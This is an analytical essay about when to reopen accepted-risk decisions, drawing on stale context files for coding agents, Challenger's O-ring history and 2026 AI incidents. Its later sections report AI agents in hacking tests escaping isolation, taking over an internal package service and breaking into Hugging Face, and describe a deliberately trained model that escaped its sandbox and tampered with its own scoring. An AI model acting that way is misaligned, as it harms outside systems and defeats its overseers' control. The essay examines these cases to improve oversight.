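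*Codified Context* (2026) reports at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one, a combat specification still named data fields that the project had replaced, so the agent connected the damage calculations to the old system. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the error.

Xu and Wu (2026) tested the problem directly in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small projects in which the context file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might tell agents to print messages to the screen while the code wrote them to a log. They then asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI to add a feature.

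The agents followed the outdated file in 90 per cent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but generally followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned it in two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu blame the fact that agents receive the context file as an instruction but the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output, partly so that the models resist prompt injection. The same training leads models to prioritize an old line in a context file over the code it once described.

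Adding one sentence to the user's settings reversed the result. The sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, and to report every inconsistency. With this instruction, the agents followed the code in 91 per cent of their choices, stopped rewriting it, and reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

This remedy could backfire for safety rules. In the experiment the file was always the outdated source, but with a safety rule the code may be wrong instead. If a context file says that the assistant opens only the sender's account, and somebody has removed that limit in one place, an agent that trusts the code will copy the unsafe version. Such an agent would also keep adding to the 107 uses of the library that the other team wanted to abandon. The sentence's request for a report is useful in either case. When a line concerns safety, the agent would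 do better to stop and ask which source is right.

### A model of changes built on stale knowledge

A misled agent does little harm if a reviewer catches its mistake. Gholinejad argues that reviewers will catch a shrinking share of these mistakes as agents get faster, and puts the argument into a small model with these symbols:

- *r* is the number of changes that agents make per week.
- *k* is the number of pieces of written knowledge, such as decisions, that each change relies on.
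- *s* is the probability that any one piece is stale, meaning that its source has changed since somebody last checked it.
- *c* is the number of changes that people can review per week.
- *ρ* is the share of changes that they do review.
- *d* is the probability that a reviewer catches a change built on stale knowledge.
- *E* is the number of such changes that escape review each week.

Each piece of knowledge is current with probability 1 − *s*. If pieces go stale independently, all *k* are current with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*, so a change relies on at least one stale piece with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. Reviewers read every change if they can keep up, and otherwise *c* out of *r*, so *ρ* = min(1, *c*/*r*). They catch a share *ρd* of the changes built on stale knowledge and miss the rest. Therefore

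*E* = *r*[1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*](1 − *ρd*)

Suppose that 5 per cent of the knowledge is stale, each change relies on five pieces, reviewers catch 80 per cent of the bad changes they read, and they can read 100 changes a week. The share of changes that rely on something stale is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6 per cent. With 100 changes a week, the reviewers read them all:

100 × 0.226 × (1 − 0.8) ≈ 4.5

With 400 changes a week, they read only a quarter:

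400 × 0.226 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 72

The agents make four times as many changes, and 16 times as many escape. The model can also be used to compare remedies at 400 changes a week.

| Remedy | Escapes per week |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Enough reviewers to read every change (*c* = 400) | 18 |
| Checks that reduce stale knowledge to 1 per cent (*s* = 0.01) | 16 |
| An automatic check of every change that catches 90 per cent | 9 |

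The last row is less impressive than it looks, because an automatic check can stop a change for relying on stale knowledge only if something has already marked that knowledge as stale. At month 9, ADR 12 was still marked "accepted", so a check that compared the sending feature with ADR 12 could have let the feature through, as the human reviewer did.

Gholinejad acknowledges that all of this comes from a model rather than measurements. *E* counts changes that rely on stale knowledge. Many of those changes will be fine, because something can change without making the record about it false. Nobody has measured *s* for decisions. If *s* were 2.2 per cent, the share of wrong paths that Ghimire and Damian estimated, the 72 would fall to 34.

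The 72 also depends on the assumption that records go stale independently. If a project's records go stale together, so that a change involves either five stale pieces or none, only 5 per cent of changes are affected and the 72 falls to 16.

The sixteenfold jump assumes that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the bad changes they read. If they caught only 20 per cent, about 18 would escape at 100 changes a week and 86 at 400. The team would be worse off at both speeds, but the increase would be less than fivefold. The 80 per cent figure may be too high, judging by the reviewer who found ADR 12 and moved on.

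There is little direct evidence on how often agents' changes go wrong in this way. Ghimire and Damian looked at 7,480 commits that could have broken one of their rules and confirmed that only 14 did. Commits with signs of AI assistance broke rules 1.8 times as often as the others, but with so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. They estimate that a firm answer would need about seven times as many commits.

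### Comparing decisions with the code

A program can also read a decision record and check whether the code follows it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 980 records from 109 projects. For each decision, a search tool found the five most relevant pieces of code. A language model then judged whether the code followed the decision, broke it, or didn't contain enough information to tell. Three other models gave their own verdicts.

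On average, the models judged that the code violated about 17 per cent of the 1,317 decisions they found in these records. That is a far higher rate of problems than the search for stale premises suggested, though both studies started from the same list of repositories. Some of the difference is artificial, because the models had to count a decision as violated if they found no trace of it in the code they saw, and the researchers treated some proposals as accepted decisions. Even so, the difference suggests that comparing records with the code can find problems that comparing records with each other misses.

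The researchers checked 305 of the decisions by hand, and the best model was right about 91 per cent of them. Its published scores imply that the code broke 65 of these decisions, and that the model found 57 of those and raised four false alarms. All four models tested were small by current standards, so newer ones would probably do better.

If a team's code rarely violates its records, a larger share of the model's alarms would be false. Suppose a company has 1,000 records and the code violates only one in 50. At the same error rates, the model would raise about 18 correct alarms and 16 false ones, so the team could no longer assume that any given alarm is right. Checking the alarms might still be worthwhile if each false one takes five minutes to dismiss.

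The models did worst on decisions that could not be checked against the code, such as those about costs or how people work. The sample included 61 of these. Going by the scores, the best model wrongly classified the code as complying with 15 of them. Such errors are dangerous in a safety record because they give false reassurance. Decisions about infrastructure and deployment were also difficult, and accounted for 42 per cent of the cases that at least one model got wrong.

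Checking compliance would not have helped with ADR 12, which accepted the risk and called for no filter. At month 9 there was still no filter, so the code complied, but the reasons for the decision no longer held. Su and colleagues gave their models the reasons only as background. A team could instead ask a model whether each reason is still true, and give it a list of everything the assistant reads and can do. Current models seem well able to do this, but none of these studies tested it on accepted risks.

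It would also require somebody to have written the reasons down. *AssumptionMiner* tries to recover unwritten ones by having a model list the choices hidden in AI-written code. For instance, a model asked to write a login system may store passwords using MD5, an outdated method, without mentioning it. The code would pass its tests but be easy to attack.

The benchmark has 180 short programming tasks with 676 such assumptions. The best combination of open models reached an F1 of 0.816 for noticing that the code contained an assumption of a given kind, such as one about error handling. When it also had to identify the actual choice, its F1 fell to 0.66. A safety reviewer needs to know the actual choice, since "this code makes some assumption about security" gives them little to act on. Only five of the 676 assumptions concerned security, so the benchmark can't show how well the method works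 on them. GPT-4o wrote the answer key, and people checked only a small part of it.

The method finds assumptions when an agent writes the code, but somebody still has to notice when those assumptions no longer hold. *Lore* proposes a command to list constraints that may be out of date, but the command has not been tried on real projects.

Like automated tests, these tools cannot check conditions that depend on people, such as ADR 7's assumption that staff open the original emails. Those conditions still need continuous monitoring.

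## Whether warnings lead anyone to reopen a decision

A measurement or an automated test can warn people that an old decision may no longer be sound, but somebody still has to act on the warning. The support team had no warning about ADR 12 to act on. NASA had years of warnings before the Challenger accident, but its managers looked into many of them and kept accepting the risk.

### The record on the O-rings

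On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its solid rocket boosters had leaked hot gas. Putty protected the two rubber O-rings in each joint, and the second was supposed to seal the joint if the first failed. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch either ring.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that as tests and flights damaged the booster rockets' sealing rings, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

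| Date | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the metal parts of the joint bent apart instead of together, which loosened the rings | Thiokol doubted that this would cause significant problems. A NASA engineer called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" |
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight |
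| February 1984 | Rings in both boosters had burned | NASA accepted up to 0.090 inches of damage, because a ring with a 0.095-inch cut had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot got past the first ring in two joints between booster sections | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but... acceptable" |
| June 1985 | In a joint at the nozzle, the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had damaged the second | NASA's booster manager imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for every flight |

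NASA did update some of its records. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident explains that NASA labelled a part "Criticality 1" if its failure could destroy the shuttle or kill someone, and "1R" if that could happen only when the backup failed too. NASA gave the joints the 1R label in 1980. In December 1982 it accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup and changed their label to 1. A part with that label needed a waiver, which NASA granted in March 1983, a week before the next flight.

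But managers went on thinking of the second ring as a backup. Several documents that tracked the damage still used the old label long afterwards, and in February 1985 a top-level review accepted the risk partly because of "redundancy". At the support desk, nobody updated the record when the product changed. Somebody at NASA did correct the record, but people kept their old beliefs, so a correct record is not enough either.

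The launch constraint forced NASA to reopen the decision. Under NASA's rules, it should have stayed in place until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not happen on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, imposed the constraint in July 1985, then used his power to waive it for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that he had to check whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience. That experience included more damage every few months, so the test became easier to pass.

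In December 1985 a senior engineering manager at Marshall, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, wanted to clear old problems off the list. Brian Russell of Thiokol recommended closing this one, although his company was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but staff marked the problem closed by mistake on 23 January, five days before the launch. The constraint therefore never came up at Challenger's final reviews. NASA's top two levels of management had apparently never known it existed.

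The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers worried that cold would stiffen the rings. Managers looked at the temperatures of the flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern. They left out the undamaged flights. Of 20 flights with joints at 66°F (19°C) or above, three had damage. All four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had it. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be

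(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3 per cent

The estimated temperature of Challenger's joints was 31°F (−1°C).

### How damage came to seem normal

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains this history as "normalization of deviance", in which people repeatedly treat departures from what they expected as normal. Her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision popularised the phrase, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

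Vaughan argues that each decision made sense to the people who made it. The shuttle had faults on every mission, so one more did not stand out. After a flight with damage, the next often had less, which convinced engineers they had fixed the problem. Some damage came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually, damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

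Every safe return also seemed to confirm that flying was safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. Suppose that each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster. NASA would still have had a

(24/25)²⁴ ≈ 38 per cent

chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last one. A run of successes that long is poor evidence that a risk is small, and nine months without a known incident at the support desk would be even poorer.

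NASA had a four-level review before each launch that was meant to be adversarial. Vaughan thinks it failed because of "structural secrecy". The senior reviewers depended on the booster project for their information, so they mostly confirmed what the project had already concluded. For example, after the cold launch of January 1985, the project produced an 18-page analysis that raised low temperature as a concern. By the top-level review, the analysis had been reduced to a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature.

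Not everyone at NASA knew about the problem, although Vaughan writes that everyone did. The chief of the Astronaut Office later called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". NASA's chief engineer said he would have insisted on a redesign in 1982 if he had known that the second ring was not a reliable backup.

For years, pieces of foam had been falling off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the orbiter, and NASA had come to accept this too. In 2003, 17 years after the Challenger accident, a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. Vaughan worked for the board that investigated, which found much the same organisational causes as before.

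### Whether the managers had a choice

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, Allinson (1998) argues that this kind of explanation excuses people who should have known better. Vaughan had called the launch a mistake but thought the participants were unlikely to have decided otherwise, given the culture they worked in. Allinson replies that the decision was not routine, because four managers overruled Thiokol's engineers, who unanimously opposed the launch. Vaughan pointed out that no rule required the middle managers to report the argument to their superiors. Allinson thinks they should have reported it anyway, especially since senior managers testified that they would have stopped the launch.

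Allinson also objects that the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe. They couldn't, because even a very dangerous launch might succeed. Allinson argues that the managers who wanted to launch should have had to show that it was safe, on the principle that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to change the status quo. But by 1986, flying with damaged seals was the status quo. It would be better to put the burden on whoever is exposing other people to the risk. The support team could do this in month 9 by asking the developers of the sending feature to show that ADR 12 still holds, instead of asking the security lead to show that it doesn't.

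Vaughan explains well why NASA kept flying in 1984 and 1985, when every shuttle returned safely, while Allinson is more convincing about the night before the Challenger launch. But even in those earlier years, many engineers never came to see the damage as normal. In October 1985, Thiokol's Bob Ebeling opened a report to his management with the word "HELP!" He came to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

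Vaughan's later chapter also allows that both accidents might have been prevented, which narrows the disagreement with Allinson. The two accounts still lead to different remedies. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would not have helped much, because their successors would have worked under the same pressures with the same information. Allinson's account implies that NASA mainly needed people who would put safety first and take responsibility for their choices.

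### OpenAI's exception for software packages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, includes a history of the decisions that led up to the incident.

OpenAI kept its test programs off the open internet, but many of them needed to install software, so it made an exception and let them fetch packages through an internal service. OpenAI describes its network controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. In effect, it accepted a risk. That was probably reasonable, because a model that could do little more than install packages would not have used the service to reach the open internet.

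Several signs then suggested that the models could do more:

- **Around 26 May**, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **On 27 June**, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test that was misusing the package service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **On 5 July**, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

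On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service. OpenAI did not connect its tests with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July. It then blocked the package service and later removed it from the research environment.

OpenAI concludes that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". (An invariant is a property that should always hold.) It explains that gaps can appear when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks, or when someone changes a system without realising that it matters for security. The support assistant had both problems. OpenAI recommends that companies keep attacking their own safeguards with AI agents. This would test whether a guarantee still holds even if nobody had noticed a relevant change.

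### An old compromise or a failure to pass on information

This may be an old compromise that nobody reopened, and the events of 5 to 7 July are the best evidence for that. OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over the service, and responded by repairing it. Reopening the compromise would have meant asking whether programs built to test hacking ability should have access to such a service at all. If anyone did ask, the answer did not change until two weeks later.

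OpenAI's staff also seem to have explained away a warning on 27 June. OpenAI doesn't say why they let the test continue. They may have thought that suspicious activity was normal in a test of hacking, which would make it a routine signal in Vaughan's sense. They had also found the cause, and may have mistaken that for solving the problem. Google may have made the same mistake when it initially told Truffle Security that the keys were working as intended.

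The other reading is that the information never reached the people in charge. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' improvised message board or understand its significance. Different groups may have seen the signs in May, June and July without anyone connecting them. Many of OpenAI's remedies are based on a similar explanation. The company plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who can pause a test or approve its return.

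Better communication would probably have helped, but poor communication is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the people who handled the July takeover already knew enough to question the exception. NASA had a similar combination of problems. Its top managers did not know about the launch constraint, but headquarters received a detailed briefing on the history of the damage in August 1985. The Commission thought that this briefing alone should have led to corrective action before the next flight, but NASA kept flying.

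OpenAI's report does not show who agreed to the package exception, when, or whether anyone recorded the decision. The exception may have had clear written conditions that people ignored, or it may have been a default setting that nobody discussed. The remedy depends on which is true. If a record had stated that test programs could use the service only to fetch software, the sightings in May would have been a reason to reopen the decision. If there was no record, nobody would have known what to reopen. The report also doesn't show whether anyone proposed removing the service on 6 July and failed to persuade others.

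Outside investigators have not filled these gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Its wording is blunter than OpenAI's, but it relies on the same report. OpenAI concedes that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

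### A rule about what to do with an alarm

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alarm had already reached OpenAI's staff on 27 June, and they let the test run. A more useful change is that OpenAI now expects teams that receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

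The new rule puts the burden of proof where Allinson wanted it. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to stop the test if the alert had counted as severe. It also means that a tired engineer at night doesn't have to argue that an expensive experiment is dangerous.

However, a pause doesn't reopen the decision that made the activity possible. OpenAI paused its hacking tests in early July, fixed the faults it knew about, and restarted them with the same exception. The restart was the best opportunity to reconsider the exception, because the tests had already stopped and a few more days' delay would have mattered relatively little. A team could require whoever approves a restart to name the earlier decision that the incident gave reason to doubt, and to sign a new decision if they want to keep the old one. For the support assistant,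 nobody could then switch sending back on after an incident by citing ADR 12.

### Escalation of commitment

People who made a decision have a particular reason to explain away warnings about it. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for the tendency to put more into a failing course of action after choosing it. In an experiment reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had business students play a manager who allocates research money between two divisions of a company. Some made the first choice themselves, while others learned that a predecessor had made it. The students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it the most money in the next round.

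Vaughan describes a similar process at NASA, in which people become committed to a decision they made once colleagues know about it and it seems to have worked. They then find it harder to reverse, even when new information contradicts it. Mulloy's six waivers fit this description, but they also fit simpler explanations, such as pressure to keep to the launch schedule, and there is no way to test whether a different manager would have done the same.

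Besides commitment to one's own choice, another obstacle is status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, which can affect even people who had no part in the original decision. According to PSNet (2005), a US government website on patient safety, the normalization of deviance has much in common with this bias. Vaughan adds that newcomers to an organisation may see that something is wrong and still go along with it once colleagues explain that this is how they do things.

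### Giving the review to somebody else

Some evidence suggests that organisations are more likely to reopen a decision when someone new is in charge. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. This is more realistic than a classroom exercise, but it doesn't prove that new managers judge better. They can blame old losses on their predecessors, which gives them a reason to write off too much. In a safety review, that bias would at least lead to caution.

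Handing over the decision can also make people hide problems. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, studied a bank that monitored loans more closely, or moved them to a different lender, when borrowers got into trouble. Lenders became reluctant to report that a borrower's condition had worsened, because that would bring extra scrutiny. A software team should expect the same if its review begins only when the person who made the original decision admits that something has changed. Boeing's employees had a similar reason to describe MCAS as part of an older function. It is safer for a failed test, a log or another team to trigger the review.

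The new reviewer also needs information that has not been filtered by the person who made the original decision. NASA's senior reviewers were different people from the booster managers, but the only information they saw about the cold launch was a one-page chart. If the security lead reviews ADR 12 by reading a summary from the developer who wants to ship the sending feature, changing the reviewer will achieve little. The security lead should look at the assistant's permissions and test it with a few hostile emails.

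A reviewer also needs the power to act. *Empowering the safety officer?* (2018) concludes from the Challenger disaster that dangerous industries need a safety officer with strong powers. The Commission had recommended an independent safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. According to Vaughan, NASA created the office but never gave it that authority. Safety staff at each NASA centre still reported to the centre's director and were funded by the activities they were supposed to check. When budgets fell, NASA cut safety staff again.

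After the Columbia accident, the investigators recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA also set up a separate engineering centre to recheck problems that earlier engineers had judged harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle programme. This forced NASA to reopen decisions on a large scale, using people who had not made them. Vaughan wondered whether the centre would have enough influence to overturn NASA's long-held beliefs while the pressure to launch continued.

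Independence alone may not be enough to get a decision reopened. OpenAI's on-call staff probably had no personal stake in the package exception, but their job was to respond to an alert, and they may not have thought that questioning the exception was part of it. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. It would also help to specify who can withdraw the original permission.

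Mulloy's waivers needed only his own approval. A small company can't afford a separate safety authority to prevent this, but it can divide the work. Whoever wrote ADR 12 should explain the old reasoning, because nobody else knows it as well. The security lead should decide whether it still holds, and should be able to switch off sending without asking the feature's owner. To overrule that decision, the head of support should have to sign a new acceptance in their own name.

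## What forced reopening costs and what it finds

If the security lead can switch off the support assistant's replies without asking anyone, the company will sometimes lose a useful feature for a week when nothing is wrong. Any rule that forces people to reopen decisions has this drawback. Every review takes time, including those that only confirm the old decision. Two AI companies rechecked much of their own past work in 2026 and published accounts of it, but most of that work concerned how they train and test models, so the accounts are an imperfect guide to decision records.

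### Anthropic's month-long freeze

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Engineers call a task, together with its tools and scoring program, an environment. A flawed environment can teach a model to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the scoring program checks only that code passes its tests, the model may learn to edit the tests.

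According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by that spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It had also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because doing so may teach a model to hide what it is doing. The company traced this to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had grown messy over time.

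In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and asked each environment's creators to test and fix it. Every fixed environment had to pass a new certification before Anthropic would train on it again. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in production for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

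That is a high rate for things already in use. But a broken task may only waste computing time, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flagged environments could have taught a model something dangerous. It also doesn't give the total number of environments or the hours spent, so outsiders can't work out how much work each discovery took. The rate can't be applied to decision records either, because an engineer can't test a record like ADR 12 by running it and watching whether a model cheats, as they can with an environment.

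Anthropic suspects that its work on environments prevented worse incidents, but it did not train an otherwise identical model without the freeze for comparison. The closest comparison is an experiment in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that they knew were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

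The researchers call this a "plausible proxy" for a training run without the quality work. It probably exaggerates the difference, because all 80 environments were flawed, while the company flagged a little over a tenth of its production environments. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can do serious harm, but it can't show how much harm the freeze prevented.

### What the reviewers missed

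Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Other flawed environments never set off a warning.

Anthropic also began a separate security effort in April. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers stayed for two months on average, they spent about 25 person-years on the effort. Among other changes, the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or the models, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

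But the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests because a misconfiguration had left a partner's test environment connected to the internet. In August it found another such incident from January, so evidence of a problem had existed for about three months before the security effort began. For most evaluations, the company had only been running automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

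A resource-intensive review can find many problems within its scope and still miss the part that goes wrong next. The freeze and the security effort probably made Anthropic safer, but neither covered the assumption that a partner had sealed its test environment.

### What other reviews cost

The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case was much smaller. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found serious gaps, including the lack of a clear point at which the case would stop applying. This effort covered only one round of comments, with little input from DeepMind. The calendar time may matter more than the hours, because DeepMind expected the case to cover successor models for four months and a three-month review would use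 up most of that period.

Recertifying the Boeing 737 MAX after its two crashes took far more work. The FAA says its review took 20 months. Thomas (2020), in *Massive effort to re-certify 737 MAX*, reports 391,000 hours of engineering and software work, or roughly 200 person-years, plus 3,000 hours of flying. FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours, according to a passage quoted by a reader on the aviation news site AVweb.

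These figures include redesigning the aircraft's software as well as reviewing it, so they are closer to what it takes to reopen a decision too late. Suppose Boeing had reopened its MCAS assessment in March 2016, and this had taken ten times as much work as the DeepMind review, or about 6,400 hours. With even a 1 in 60 chance of avoiding the recertification, the review would have saved at least as many hours on average as it took, before counting the 346 deaths. However, Boeing didn't know in 2016 which of its many assessments would matter. If it had to reopen more than about 60 to find the bad one, the reviews would have taken more hours than they saved, though preventing the deaths would still have justified many more reviews.

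OpenAI had to recheck its work in a hurry after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each one to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It reports "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no total. Monitoring continues to add roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

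### Delay, tired reviewers and new faults

A pause can delay safety work as well as new products. When OpenAI moved its paused research to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, which suggests that the pause had stopped some of that work too.

The commercial cost of a delay is harder to determine. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company put off training by at least six weeks, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to the model's release. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called the company's delays "costly", but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan,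 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought a slower, safer Anthropic was worth more, but one day's trading is weak evidence of that because share prices move for many reasons.

The commercial cost also depends on what competitors do. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a rival, but if every company has to pause under the same conditions, nobody gains much by skipping the review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called that summer's pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A company that decides for itself when to reopen its work will be tempted to do so when a delay would cost it little money, which may not be when the risk is highest.

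Too many reviews can also make each one worse. People who see many false alarms start to dismiss warnings, a problem known as alarm fatigue. This may be why Anthropic's reviewers rejected correct flags. The company doesn't give the reason, but it plans to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag and to make its monitors more precise, so false alarms were presumably part of the problem.

With invented numbers, suppose that a security lead reviews ten records a month, of which two have lapsed, and spots a lapsed one 80 per cent of the time. The lead finds 1.6 a month on average. The company then adds 40 low-risk records to the list, only one of which has lapsed. The lead now has to rush, and spots lapsed records 40 per cent of the time:

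3 × 0.4 = 1.2

The lead does five times as many reviews and finds fewer problems.

Finally, a review may lead to a change that causes new trouble, as when Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to correct a handling problem. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case give two other examples of the damage one faulty change can do. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither change came from reopening an old safety decision, but a new filter or access limit reaches customers the same way. A team can reduce the danger by releasing the fix to a few users first.

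### A rule for when reopening pays

A team can weigh these costs with a simple rule. It should reopen a decision when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where

- *p* is the chance that the acceptance no longer holds
- *q* is the chance that a review finds this, if it is true
- *L* is the loss that the team then avoids
- *C* is the cost of the review, including any delay.

Suppose that the security lead is thinking about reopening ADR 12 just before the support assistant starts to send its own replies. The product has gained two features since launch, so the lead guesses that *p* is 0.5. A decent review would probably notice a lapse, so *q* is 0.8. Without a review now, the next one is due in three months, by which time the team should expect to lose $60,000 to data theft. The review takes $200 of staff time, and holding the feature back for a week costs another $1,000 because staff have to keep sending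 replies by hand. The two sides are

0.5 × 0.8 × $60,000 = $24,000

and $1,200, so the lead should reopen the record. The guess about *p* hardly matters here. Reopening pays as long as *p* is above

$1,200 / (0.8 × $60,000) = 2.5 per cent

Now take a tool at the same company that reads old emails and gives each one a tag such as "refund" or "delivery". The team accepted the risk that a hostile email could make the model choose the wrong tag, because managers use the tags only for a monthly chart. If that risk has grown, the chart might mislead a manager into paying for $150 of unnecessary overtime. With a *p* of 0.2 and a *q* of 0.9, the expected benefit of a review is

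0.2 × 0.9 × $150 = $27

which is far less than the $200 it costs. Even if the team were certain that the acceptance had lapsed, the benefit would be only $135. It can leave this record alone, as Liebowitz and Margolis would advise.

The rule leads to a bad decision if the team takes *L* from the old record. ADR 12 covered only wrong answers, which cost about $100 a month. Over three months that makes *L* $300, so the expected benefit falls to $120 and the lead leaves the record closed. To estimate *L* properly, the lead has to ask what a hostile email could make the assistant do today. The estimate for the tags also depends on how they are used now. If somebody has started using them to decide which refunds to pay automatically, $150 is much too low.

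The team should also subtract the harm a fix may do. Limiting the assistant to the sender's own account could stop couples from asking about shared orders. If that has a one in ten chance of costing $5,000 in complaints and repairs, *L* falls by $500. This makes no difference to ADR 12, but the same $500 would be a good reason not to change the tagging tool.

### Unknown chances and catastrophic losses

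Often nobody knows *p*. Published measurements don't provide it, since studies got very different figures even for outdated paths in context files, which are much easier to check than the reasons for accepting a risk. A team can get a rough figure by reviewing a random sample of its own records. If 3 of 30 have lapsed, the best estimate is 10 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be from 2 to 27 per cent. That is precise enough to justify reopening if it is worthwhile above 1 per cent, but not to decide if the threshold is 15 per cent, which falls within the range. The average can also mislead, because a record about a product that has changed every month is more likely to have lapsed than one about a product nobody has touched.

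Teams may overestimate *q* as well. For the Nimrod, *p* and *L* were both high, but the people who wrote its safety case already assumed it was safe, so *q* was close to zero. Spending more on the same kind of review would not have helped.

The rule is least useful when the possible loss is catastrophic. Suppose that a lapsed assumption about a powerful AI model could lead to 1,000 deaths, and that the company values this loss at $10 billion. A review costs $80,000 and has an even chance of finding the problem. Here *p* has to be the chance that the assumption has failed and that the disaster would follow. If *p* is one in 10,000, the expected benefit is

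0.0001 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $500,000

and the company should do the review. If *p* is one in a million, the benefit is $5,000 and it should not. Nobody can tell these two chances apart for an event that has never happened, so whoever picks the estimate has really picked the answer.

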